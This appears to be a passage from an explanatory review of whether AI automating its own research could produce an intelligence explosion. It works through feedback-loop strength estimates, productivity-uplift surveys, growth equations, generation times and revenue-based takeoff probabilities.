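Much of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the models got better. If that trend continues up to the amount of compute that notable models typically used in 2023, the switch to Transformers improves efficiency by a factor of about 350. A better rule for dividing compute between bigger models and more data adds a further factor of 3.7, and it also matters more at large scale. With the smaller improvements included, the total gain is about 3,360-fold. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model they tested had only 29 million parameters. But if it is roughly right, the Transformer and the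 compute rule account for 88 per cent of the doublings in efficiency that they could explain.

If a company invented nothing new and simply trained the same kind of model with more compute every year, its algorithms would seem to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, because their advantage widens with scale, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. When economists estimate the return to research, they may therefore be crediting research effort with some progress that came from buying chips. That progress would stop if a company had to manage with the chips it already had.

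Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case. Forecasters often assume that capability is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, or A × T. Suppose instead that

capability = min(A, T) × T

so that better algorithms help only until A reaches T.

| A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

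While algorithms and compute grow together, the two formulas give the same results, so we could not learn from past data which one is right. In the last row, AI researchers have made the algorithms ten times better, but training compute is still 100. Capability rises tenfold under the usual formula, but under the other it stays at 10,000 however much further A rises.

Cunningham and colleagues also reply to this argument. Companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were planning to train larger models. They had little reason to look for algorithms that make better use of a fixed amount of compute. Researchers who could not get more chips would look for such algorithms, as university laboratories already do to some extent, and AI systems doing research could do the same.

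The NanoGPT contest gives this reply some support. Its contributors always have the same eight chips, yet between January 2025 and April 2026 they made training more than twice as fast, mostly with what METR considers original ideas. The contest involves only one very small model, and training faster is not quite the same as using less compute. But it shows that progress on a fixed set of chips can be quick when people aim for it. It also means that the return measured at AI companies, where compute kept growing, comes from somewhat different research than an AI confined to its existing chips would do.

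### Why AI could have a higher return than people

The strongest reason to think that data from human research understate the return is that AI researchers improve along with the algorithms. Human researchers' abilities hardly changed while they improved the algorithms. After automation, an improvement could let a company run more AI researchers and also make each one more capable. If doubling efficiency quadrupled effective research effort instead of doubling it, any return above 0.5 would be enough for acceleration.

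Cunningham and colleagues treat an improvement in AI as equivalent to having more copies of it. An older study implies that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth about 16 to 35 per cent more copies. At 15 points a year, a year of progress would be equivalent to having between 10 and 90 times as many copies. They warn that this estimate is out of date and combines results from different tasks and models, so it hardly narrows down the effect. Still, the quality of the AI could matter at least as much as the number of copies.

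The quality of research agents can change quickly. In the NanoGPT study, GPT-5 found no improvements, while GPT-5.5, less than a year newer, found improvements that would have cost more than $2,000 in human labour. Neither METR nor Kirgis and his co-authors tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so some of the failures they describe may already be out of date. METR expects that agents' returns will eventually no longer fall faster than people's. At that point, people would not catch up with agents at any budget, and the record of human research might become a better guide to automated research.

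AI researchers are also cheap. According to Redwood Research, leading models cost about 3 per cent of what a person would on the longest tasks they can do with a 50 per cent success rate, and this share has not risen as the tasks have got longer. A company can therefore buy much more research at once. If λ, the exponent on research effort, is 0.6, thirty times as much effort makes progress nearly eight times as fast. But the low price does not change how much harder the next improvement is to find, so it causes a one-off speedup and leaves the return unchanged. The same is true if AI researchers think faster than people.

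Better coordination could raise the return. Human researchers duplicate one another's work, which is part of why λ is below 1. Copies of an AI could share every result immediately and divide the work without rivalry. If this raised λ from 0.6 to 0.9 while β stayed at 0.4, the return would rise from 1.5 to 2.25. But copies of the same model may keep having the same ideas, which would make λ lower than it is for people. METR ran each model only once on NanoGPT, so its results don't show whether ten copies would have found ten times as many improvements or all found the same few settings.

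## The 2026 estimate of how strong the feedback loop is

The return to research measures how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, but not how much research effort a better AI adds, so it covers only part of the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues combine this return with two other quantities to estimate the strength of the whole loop. They conclude that in September 2026 the loop was probably too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. In a note for METR, two of them call the estimate "very loose" and a first draft.

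### The three factors

loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

Both responses are elasticities, and progress accelerates by itself if their product is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because they assume efficiency and effort both triple each year.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across the models in Epoch AI's data, doubling training compute is associated with a score about 4.5 points higher. In the formula's units, each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7, so the elasticity of capability with respect to training compute is 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency also adds 4.5 points.

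These figures are roughly consistent. If each year training compute grows four- to fivefold and efficiency triples, the best models should gain 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the 14 to 16 that Epoch AI has measured.

The remaining factor is how much research effort grows when AI gains a point. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on this, so they calculate how much it would have to grow for algorithms to keep improving at the same percentage rate. With a return of 1, effort must grow as fast as efficiency. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, so those 0.065 points must add 1 per cent to research effort, and a full point must add about 15 per cent. If a point adds more than that, progress speeds up without extra people or chips from outside. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold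 if switching to it made research 15 per cent more productive.

### From a fourfold uplift to a loop strength

To estimate how close Anthropic is to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code. Studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. That is a compounding gain of about 9 per cent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold uplift.

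Cunningham and colleagues compare 9 per cent with 15 per cent. Dividing the first figure by the second, before rounding, gives a loop strength of about 0.56. The paper does not report this value or the other loop strengths below, which are calculated from published numbers.

The staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, but the calculation uses the 16 points from Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher, the gain per point was smaller. The fourfold figure is also probably too high. It comes from the Mythos Preview system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, in which Anthropic gives the average answer as "on the order of 4×" but does not publish the question.

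The estimate depends heavily on how the question is worded. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asks how much faster everybody at the company would have to work without AI for the company to be equally well off. In spring 2026 he guessed about 1.55 times, with low confidence. Employees may have answered a different question, such as how long last week's tasks would have taken them without AI. That gives a higher number, because people use AI for many things they would otherwise have skipped.

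Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers to estimate separately how much AI had changed the speed and the value of their work. The median estimate was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on how METR asked the question. If AI saves a week of coding on a dashboard that nobody much needed, for example, it adds a lot to the speed estimate but little to the value estimate.

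Even the answers about value may be too high. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. Seven people in the new survey claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff, who know about the earlier study, gave the lowest estimates of any group. However, most respondents did not work at leading AI companies, where the uplift may be larger.

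Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, based an estimate on Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code rather than on surveys. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI does not help with the other half, the uplift under a standard economic model is the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This result hardly changes if coding is a better or worse substitute for other research work. Kwa lowers it to about 2.5, mainly because AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI also needs almost twice as many lines for the same job, the uplift is about 2. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

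An uplift in people's productivity also overstates the growth in research effort, because research needs chips for experiments. Redwood Research suggests that effort is roughly proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experimental compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, a fourfold uplift raises effort only 2.1-fold. Anthropic is more pessimistic. It estimates that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one its staff reported, whereas Redwood Research thinks about a 5.3-fold uplift would be enough.

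The table spreads each estimate over the same 16 points. The last column accounts for the fixed supply of chips, using the exponent of 0.55.

| Source of the uplift | Uplift | Gain per ECI point | Loop strength | Loop strength with chips fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, lowest median | 1.4 | 2% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55 | 3% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| METR's survey, highest median | 2 | 4% | 0.28 | 0.15 |
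| Kwa's estimate | 2.5 | 6% | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Anthropic's staff | 4 | 9% | 0.56 | 0.31 |

Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. All these estimates are below 1, but they differ by a factor of seven.

### Changing the other two factors

The conclusion is less secure if algorithms improve faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. One of the estimates they list has efficiency rising tenfold a year. If effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 instead of 1, and each ECI point has to add only about 7 per cent to research effort to reach the threshold. The fourfold uplift then gives a loop strength of about 1.2, which is above the threshold, and METR's survey range gives 0.29 to 0.59.

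However, the tenfold estimate does not fit well with the response of 6.5. If efficiency rose tenfold a year while training compute grew four- to fivefold, models should have gained about 25 ECI points a year, but they gained only 15. One explanation is that 6.5 is too high. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a simple comparison across models can overstate the effect of compute by including gains that came from algorithms. A response of about 3.9 would fit both tenfold progress and the observed gain. The fourfold uplift would then give a loop strength of about 0.7, again below the threshold.

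The simple product also omits two loops that would raise the total. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues discuss this loop in an appendix and think it is currently weak, because the agents in the NanoGPT study gained so little from extra spending. Better AI also brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. They leave that loop out of the estimate partly because it works more slowly. With either loop included, progress could keep accelerating on its own even if the core loop's strength was somewhat below 1.

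An estimate based only on Anthropic could also miss an acceleration of the whole industry. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold and extends it to companies that learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an internal loop strength of 0.7, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined strength is 1.1.

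### What a loop below the threshold does to growth

A feedback loop whose strength, G, is below 1 is too weak to sustain itself, but it still speeds up progress. Once growth has settled, the loop multiplies the growth that outside inputs alone would support by 1/(1 − G). Loop strengths of 0.14, 0.28 and 0.56 multiply growth by about 1.2, 1.4 and 2.3. The outside inputs include training compute as well as people and chips for experiments, because a bigger training run also produces a better AI researcher.

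Data from before the threshold can help to predict what happens after it, because anyone who knew the actual growth rate and the rate that outside inputs alone would support could calculate G while it was still well below 1. But a weak loop is hard to detect. When G is 0.14, the loop adds 16 per cent to the growth rate. The published figures are consistent with research effort growing either 2.8-fold or 3.2-fold a year, and that difference changes the expected growth rate by almost as much.

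The formula holds only if the elasticities stay constant and growth has had time to settle, which could take years. Suppose algorithmic efficiency is tripling each year, λ and β in Jones's equation are both 0.6, and the loop strength suddenly rises from zero to 0.56. Growth then takes almost two years to get halfway from its old rate to the new one, and nearly four to come within 10 per cent of the new rate. Anthropic's coding agents have not existed for that long, and their effect on research has changed greatly. METR found that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as before, which is close to the multiplier of 2.3 but does not confirm it, because growth may not have settled.

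Passing the threshold might not look dramatic either, because in Burtsev's model growth just above it looks like ordinary acceleration. The time a company needs to turn an improvement into a better successor also limits how fast growth can be. With a feedback strength of 1.5 and a cycle of half a year, the lead from a small improvement can't double faster than about every ten months, however many researchers or chips the company adds.

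### Why the response is probably rising

The 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, but the threshold depends on what the next point adds. Suppose the first eight points raised uplift only from 1 to 1.3, and the other eight raised it from 1.3 to 4. The average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last eight points would have added about 15 per cent, for a loop strength of about 0.9.

Cunningham and colleagues expect something like this pattern. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's code figures also fit the pattern. According to Kwa, output per person was 2.5 times its earlier level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Respondents to METR's survey expected the opposite. They estimated their uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, but forecast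 only 2.5 for March 2027, a smaller percentage rise than in the previous year.

The response may also rise because companies spend more on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, the response equals the share of research spending spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by how much a point improves each one. If a point is worth 35 per cent more copies of the AI, the top of the older study's range, a company would reach the threshold when it spent about half its research budget on running AI. If a point is worth 16 per cent more copies, the bottom of the range, spending the whole budget would fall just short.

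No laboratory publishes that share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that internal coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. The average since early 2025 is weak evidence about a company whose use of AI is changing that fast.

METR's investigation of Anthropic, published two months after the paper, allows a more recent estimate. By its figures, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Redwood Research attributes a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which uplift does not affect. If that is right, algorithms must have improved about twice as fast as before. Even if the entire speedup came in the year from October 2025, and the models gained only 15 points in that time, the loop strength would be about 0.3. If researchers duplicate one another's work enough for λ to be 0.6, effort must have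 grown more to produce the same speedup, and the loop strength would be about 0.5. With the top of METR's range for the speedup, it would be about 0.9. Anthropic's models probably gained more than 15 points, which would lower all three figures.

The redactions are not the only reason to treat that evidence cautiously. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions critics who attribute the gains to spending on compute, which has grown even faster. METR had ruled out this explanation. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought hiring, new data or a breakthrough might have started the speedup but could not explain why it lasted. Zinner (2026) writes in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*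 that METR is much less certain about the cause than about the speedup itself. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI, which is a doubling of the pace. The pace can double with a loop strength well below 1.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and the ECI also consists of tasks with checkable answers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which make AI useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for the feedback loop to accelerate.

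If algorithmic efficiency starts to grow twice as fast, but each 1 per cent gain raises broad capabilities by only half as much as before, AI would get better at research ever more quickly while its usefulness elsewhere would improve at the old rate. This could happen if writing faster training code needs mainly computing power and a score to aim at, while running a hospital ward needs data that nobody has collected. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems without being much use for anything else.

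As a result, progress would accelerate very unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues imagine AI solving old problems in mathematics and finding new materials by computation while progress in messier fields remains slow. They also think a narrow system being optimized for benchmark scores might find a method that lets AI learn from far fewer examples, and broad capabilities would then catch up quickly.

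Some gradualists expect weaker AI to transform the economy first. This requires broad capabilities to improve early, and an ECI-based estimate of the feedback loop's strength can't show whether they will.

### Growth spurts

A loop strength above 1 may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues give an example of such a growth spurt, in which the total compute for training is the sum of what two processes use, and AI can improve only one of them. At the start, each process uses 50 units of compute.

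| Improvement in the second process | Cost of the first | Cost of the second | Total cost | Overall gain in efficiency from this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 100 | – |
| 10-fold | 50 | 5 | 55 | 1.8-fold |
| 100-fold | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 | 1.09-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 50 | 0.05 | 50.05 | 1.01-fold |

The first tenfold improvement nearly doubles overall efficiency, while the third barely changes it. Anyone who measured the feedback loop during the first improvement would greatly overestimate how long the acceleration could last.

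Some algorithms also have limited room to improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves half of what the chip can do, it can become at most twice as fast. AI is likely to help most with improvements that are cheap to test, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new model designs, which require expensive training runs to test. If so, a spurt might begin soon but stop before it reached the more expensive parts of research.

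Burtsev's simulations suggest that even a short spurt can have lasting effects, because the progress made during it remains after it ends. Without feedback, his model reaches an illustrative human-level threshold after 24 years and a much higher, superhuman one after 96. In one scenario with feedback, the loop strength rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before human level, yet AI reaches the two thresholds after 13 and 25 years. In another, the loop strength never reaches 1, and AI reaches them after 21 and 74 years. Burtsev chose the parameters to compare mechanisms, so the dates are not forecasts.

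### What the laboratories could measure

Cunningham and colleagues think that arguably the most important measurement work for this question is to estimate the loop's strength, track it over time and predict when it might pass 1. Most of the data they need exist only inside AI companies.

To estimate the return to research, they ask companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast efficiency is growing. They also ask for spending to be broken down into staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and for separate headcounts of researchers and engineers. To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they ask for measurements at several model sizes, because algorithms that work best at large scale break the assumption that efficiency and compute are interchangeable.

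How strongly research effort responds to capability is the least certain factor and the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest recording what share of technical advances AI produces, and testing agents, people and mixed teams on real training problems at different budgets. They would most like a randomised trial that measures how much productivity rises as capability increases.

Trials that compare work with and without AI no longer work well. METR (2026) reported in February that more and more developers refused to do half of their tasks without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they were holding back some tasks they did not want to do without it. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, so its estimate of how much AI helps was probably too low.

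A company could avoid this problem by giving every research team one of two models and comparing the results. Suppose it gave a new model to half of its teams a few months before the rest, and the new model scored three points higher than the old one. At the threshold, the first group should get about 50 per cent more research done. With the 9 per cent per point implied by the fourfold uplift, the difference would be about 30 per cent, and with the lowest figure from METR's survey it would be about 6 per cent. The company would still have to judge how much the research was worth, and METR recommends asking managers or productivity specialists rather than the researchers themselves. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the response was rising towards the threshold, even if the graph of capabilities looked smooth.

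## Growth equations that share a past and differ in the future

Trials like these might eventually show that the loop has passed the threshold, which would mean that progress accelerates without extra people or chips. They would not show how far progress would go. In Ord's starting equation, any r above 1 makes the curve reach infinity at a finite date. Much of his paper is about whether other equations give the same result.

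### When growth reaches infinity

Ord replaces the power of A with an unspecified function:

rate of improvement = f(A)

The function can have any shape as long as it stays above zero, so that progress never stops. At this rate, a small improvement dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ gives the time needed to reach any higher level, and adding them up without end gives

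time to reach infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the total is finite, A becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. If the total has no limit, A stays finite on every date, however fast it grows.

In exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many doublings take forever. With r at 1.05, the doublings get slightly shorter each time, and all of them together take only about 29 times as long as the first. Ord's main example of something in between is

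rate of improvement = A × log A

The percentage growth rate is now log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But log A rises too slowly for A ever to reach infinity. Getting from 2 to 2^10 takes as long as getting from 2^10 to 2^100, or from 2^100 to 2^1,000. Each stretch contains ten times as many doublings as the one before, but there is always another stretch, and it takes just as long.

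Ord thinks progress could follow this equation if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A, perhaps because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation because its growth doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. Ord admits that few equations behave this way, and that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily slow growth to an exponential rate or below.

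### Three equations fitted to the same data

Suppose a company's AI can do the work of 1 million researchers at first and 10 million two years later. All three of these equations pass through both figures (ln is the natural logarithm, and the rates are per year):

- rate = 1.151 × A
- rate = 0.0771 × A × ln A
- rate = 0.545 × A^1.05

| Years elapsed | Exponential | A log A | A^1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
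| 0 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1 | 3.16 million | 3.03 million | 3.06 million |
| 2 | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| 4 | 100 million | 147 million | 135 million |
| 10 | 10^11 | 10^13.0 | 10^12.8 |
| 14 | 10^13 | 10^17.7 | 10^18.4 |
| 18 | 10^15 | 10^24.0 | 10^39.4 |
| 18.4 | 10^15.2 | 10^24.8 | infinite |

During the first two years, the curves never differ by more than 5 per cent, which is far less than the differences between published estimates of AI progress. An exponential fitted to two years of the A log A curve would account for more than 99.9 per cent of the variation in log A, so a very good fit would be little help in identifying the right equation.

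Measuring elasticities would not settle whether A reaches infinity in finite time either. Over those two years, a 1 per cent rise in A raises the rate of improvement by 1.06 to 1.07 per cent under A log A, and by 1.05 per cent under A^1.05. A log A has the higher elasticity but never reaches infinity, because its elasticity keeps falling towards 1 as A grows. Rising growth rates do not guarantee that a measure reaches infinity either. In another of Ord's examples, a measure of AI grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next, then 30. If that pattern continued, the measure would eventually exceed every exponential but stay finite.

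Whether A reaches infinity depends on f at every level, including levels far beyond the data. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the equation, local measurements can't confirm or rule out an explosion. He still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it. Burtsev recommends estimating the strength of the feedback over successive development cycles, because the slope of a benchmark graph is a poor guide to that strength.

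METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete have the same problem. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that an exponential fits these data very well, while a straight line and a hyperbola fit badly. But METR notes that a double exponential, the kind of growth A log A produces, can look almost the same as an exponential. So can the early part of an S-shaped curve that later levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) uses METR's own results for 15 leading models to dispute the exponential reading.

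Even so, some forecasts are better than others. By year 4, the exponential in the table is about a third below the A log A curve, so two more years of reasonably accurate data could rule one of them out. The two accelerating curves are harder to separate. The one heading for infinity stays below the other until shortly before year 12, when both have grown more than ten-millionfold since the data ended. A physical limit may well stop growth before then, in which case it would never matter which equation was right.

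We cannot tell infinite growth from enormous growth, but that matters less than whether progress will accelerate at all once AI does the research, and how far it can go before something stops it. Theory can also help where curve fitting fails. Fermi could extrapolate from a few neutron counts because he already knew the formula from physics. For AI, data from before automation have a further weakness, because full automation changes the equation, as happens in Jones's equation when AI replaces a fixed human workforce.

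### Infinity on one scale only

Some measures of AI can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI fails at 10 per cent of tasks of some kind, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a year. The average number of tasks per failure is 10 at the start, 20 after five years, 100 after nine and infinite after ten. This is hyperbolic growth, but the AI has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks. Ord thinks METR's measure of task length is somewhat similar. An AI that could complete tasks of any length on the benchmark might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

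Many models of the feedback loop use algorithmic efficiency for A, which raises a related doubt. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that if enough cheap AI labour could always make up for a lack of ability, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. Ord likewise says that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, but adds that they may give something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

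### Generation time

In the equations so far, each improvement speeds up research as soon as it appears. In practice, a company has to build a new AI before that AI can help build the next one. Ord shows that this delay, the generation time, largely determines whether growth can reach infinity.

An AI that starts at A = 1 and improves by A² per generation reaches infinite A after one generation if the gains arrive continuously. If they arrive only at the end of each generation, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Growth keeps accelerating, but with a fixed generation time A can't reach infinity, because only a finite number of generations fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. This holds however steeply the gain per generation rises with A.

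Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if generations shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into that time. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. On the new computers they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years.

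Shortening each generation does not always make A infinite in a finite time. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit, so A is finite at every date even if each generation multiplies it by 2^A. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, infinitely many generations fit into about a century, and A becomes infinite in that time even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to it.

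Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

He therefore finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. AI would first improve exponentially at the speed of human research, then accelerate as automation shortened the generations. Once the generations could get no shorter, growth would be exponential again, but much faster, and it would eventually level off.

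Even if growth stays exponential, shorter generations could make it very fast. If each generation makes AI 50 per cent better, AI improves 1.5-fold in a year with one generation, about fivefold with four and about 130-fold with twelve. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speedup, which would fit a decade of progress into each year, could be dangerous.

### How long a generation takes now

The roughly three months of training are only part of the generation time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) says that new frontier models came out one to two years apart. Companies also need time to find improvements, test them and evaluate the finished model before researchers rely on it.

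Release dates can overstate the generation time, because companies use some models internally before releasing them. Counting finished models can understate it, because training runs can overlap. A better record would show when researchers found an improvement and when a model containing it began helping them with further research.

AI companies could keep such records now, while people still do much of the work. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times. These figures would show how many cycles the loop now completes in a year, but not how short a cycle could become after automation.

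Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, explains that if training algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time instead of training a better one. His rough central estimate is that, after full automation, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of software research doubles. Halving the training time as well requires a sixth doubling, so on this estimate retraining makes acceleration take only about 20 per cent longer.

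The delay is much longer if full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In Davidson's simple models of this case, software efficiency initially doubles about once a month.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | Months to infinity without retraining | With a 30-day first training run | With a 100-day first training run |
|---|---|---|---|
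| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already become much shorter, or AI can improve a great deal without retraining, for example through better prompts and tools.

Every case in the table reaches infinity because these models put no limit on how fast retraining can get. Davidson does not expect literal infinity and says AI would hit some other limit first. If the models included a minimum training time, they would behave as Ord predicts, and the acceleration would end in fast exponential growth.

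### Several kinds of research at once

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, which Cunningham and colleagues leave to future work. The model has a technological feedback loop, in which research and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns in each sector.

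An example with invented numbers shows why the other sectors matter. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in AI software leads, through software research alone, to a further improvement of 0.9 per cent. This loop is too weak to sustain itself. But suppose 1 per cent better software also leads to 0.3 per cent better chips, and 1 per cent better chips lead to 0.5 per cent better software. The route through chips then adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 per cent, which brings the total to 1.05 per cent, above the 1 per cent threshold for the combined loop to sustain itself.

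In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and his co-authors automate all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors. Their model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite growth at a finite date, within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

The trends help set the constants in this simulation, but the form of the equations comes from economic theory. As the three fitted curves show, equations that never reach infinity can fit similar trends. The six-year result therefore depends on both the data and the theory, and the data alone can't show that the theory will still hold after automation.

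### Where the models disagree

Ord would probably object that the six-year simulation makes infinity too easy to reach. He cites the model of Davidson and his co-authors as an example of recent work that treats A as computational efficiency and raises it to a power. In continuous equations of this kind, any growth that stays faster than exponential reaches infinity, so the singularity comes partly from the choice of equation. If generations have a minimum length, the same loop would produce very fast growth but no singularity. Ord would probably interpret the six-year date as the point by which the model must have stopped describing reality.

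He could also ask how many generations of AI fit into six years. If each takes three months, there are 24, and each would have to be about 1.8 times as good as the last for AI to improve a millionfold. If each takes a year, there are six, and each would have to be ten times as good as the last. The loop through chips may be slower still. If a new way of printing chips takes more than six years to develop, this part of the loop would not complete one cycle before the simulated singularity. Better chip designs for existing factories could help sooner.

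Davidson and his co-authors could reply that an intelligence explosion doesn't require growth to reach infinity, and Ord accepts this. Davidson's work on retraining also suggests that delays would slow the acceleration without preventing it, at least while training times can keep falling. In a model with several sectors, progress in chips or extra spending on research could sustain growth after software improvements became harder to find.

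The two sides disagree more about how an explosion would end than about how it would begin, since in both accounts AI progress accelerates while automation spreads and generations get shorter. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord said that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he did not rule one out. His forecast is more cautious than his equations require, because they allow years of very fast growth. How fast depends largely on how short a generation can become.

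## How far the data should move a forecast

Forecasters cannot tell from past curves which equation AI progress will follow, but they still have to put a probability on an explosion. In 2023 Paul Christiano tried to estimate how much the record so far should change that probability. He used AI revenue rather than benchmark scores because the two camps disagree about how much AI will earn before growth becomes explosive.

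### Christiano's revenue calculation

On the gradual view, as Christiano describes it, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth explodes. On the fast view they will earn less, but its defenders rarely say how much less. Christiano spread the fast view's probability evenly across orders of magnitude, from $10 million, roughly what ten people in a basement might make, to $10 trillion, just short of the gradual view. The fast view then gives the same probability to an explosion when revenue is between $10 million and $100 million as to one when it is between $1 trillion and $10 trillion.

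The range contains six tenfold steps. Christiano guessed that large general-purpose AI systems would bring in about $1 billion in 2023, which is two steps up from the bottom. If the fast view was right, there was a one-in-three chance that the explosion would already have come by then, and a two-in-three chance that it would not. On the gradual view, revenue was certain to get that far without an explosion. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by ⅔, or 3 to 2 in favour of the gradual view. In general,

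likelihood ratio = tenfold steps in the whole range ÷ steps still to come

At $100 billion only two of the six steps remain, and the ratio is 3 to 1.

Revenue has since reached about that level. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion at the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI's at just over $40 billion in August, and Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), put it at nearly $70 billion in late September. Together, the two companies earn roughly $105 billion to $135 billion a year. These figures are unaudited, come partly from unnamed sources, and project recent revenue over a full year.

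The table uses $120 billion, the middle of that range. It also repeats the calculation with a ceiling of $100 trillion, because Christiano later accepted that his opponents' view would not strictly be false until AI earned about that much. Each percentage is the probability that someone who started at 50 per cent would end up giving to a fast takeoff.

| AI revenue a year | Ratio favouring gradual, $10 trillion ceiling | Belief in fast takeoff | Ratio favouring gradual, $100 trillion ceiling | Belief in fast takeoff |
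|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.5 | 40% | 1.4 | 42% |
| $100 billion | 3.0 | 25% | 2.3 | 30% |
| $120 billion | 3.1 | 24% | 2.4 | 29% |
| $1 trillion | 6.0 | 14% | 3.5 | 22% |

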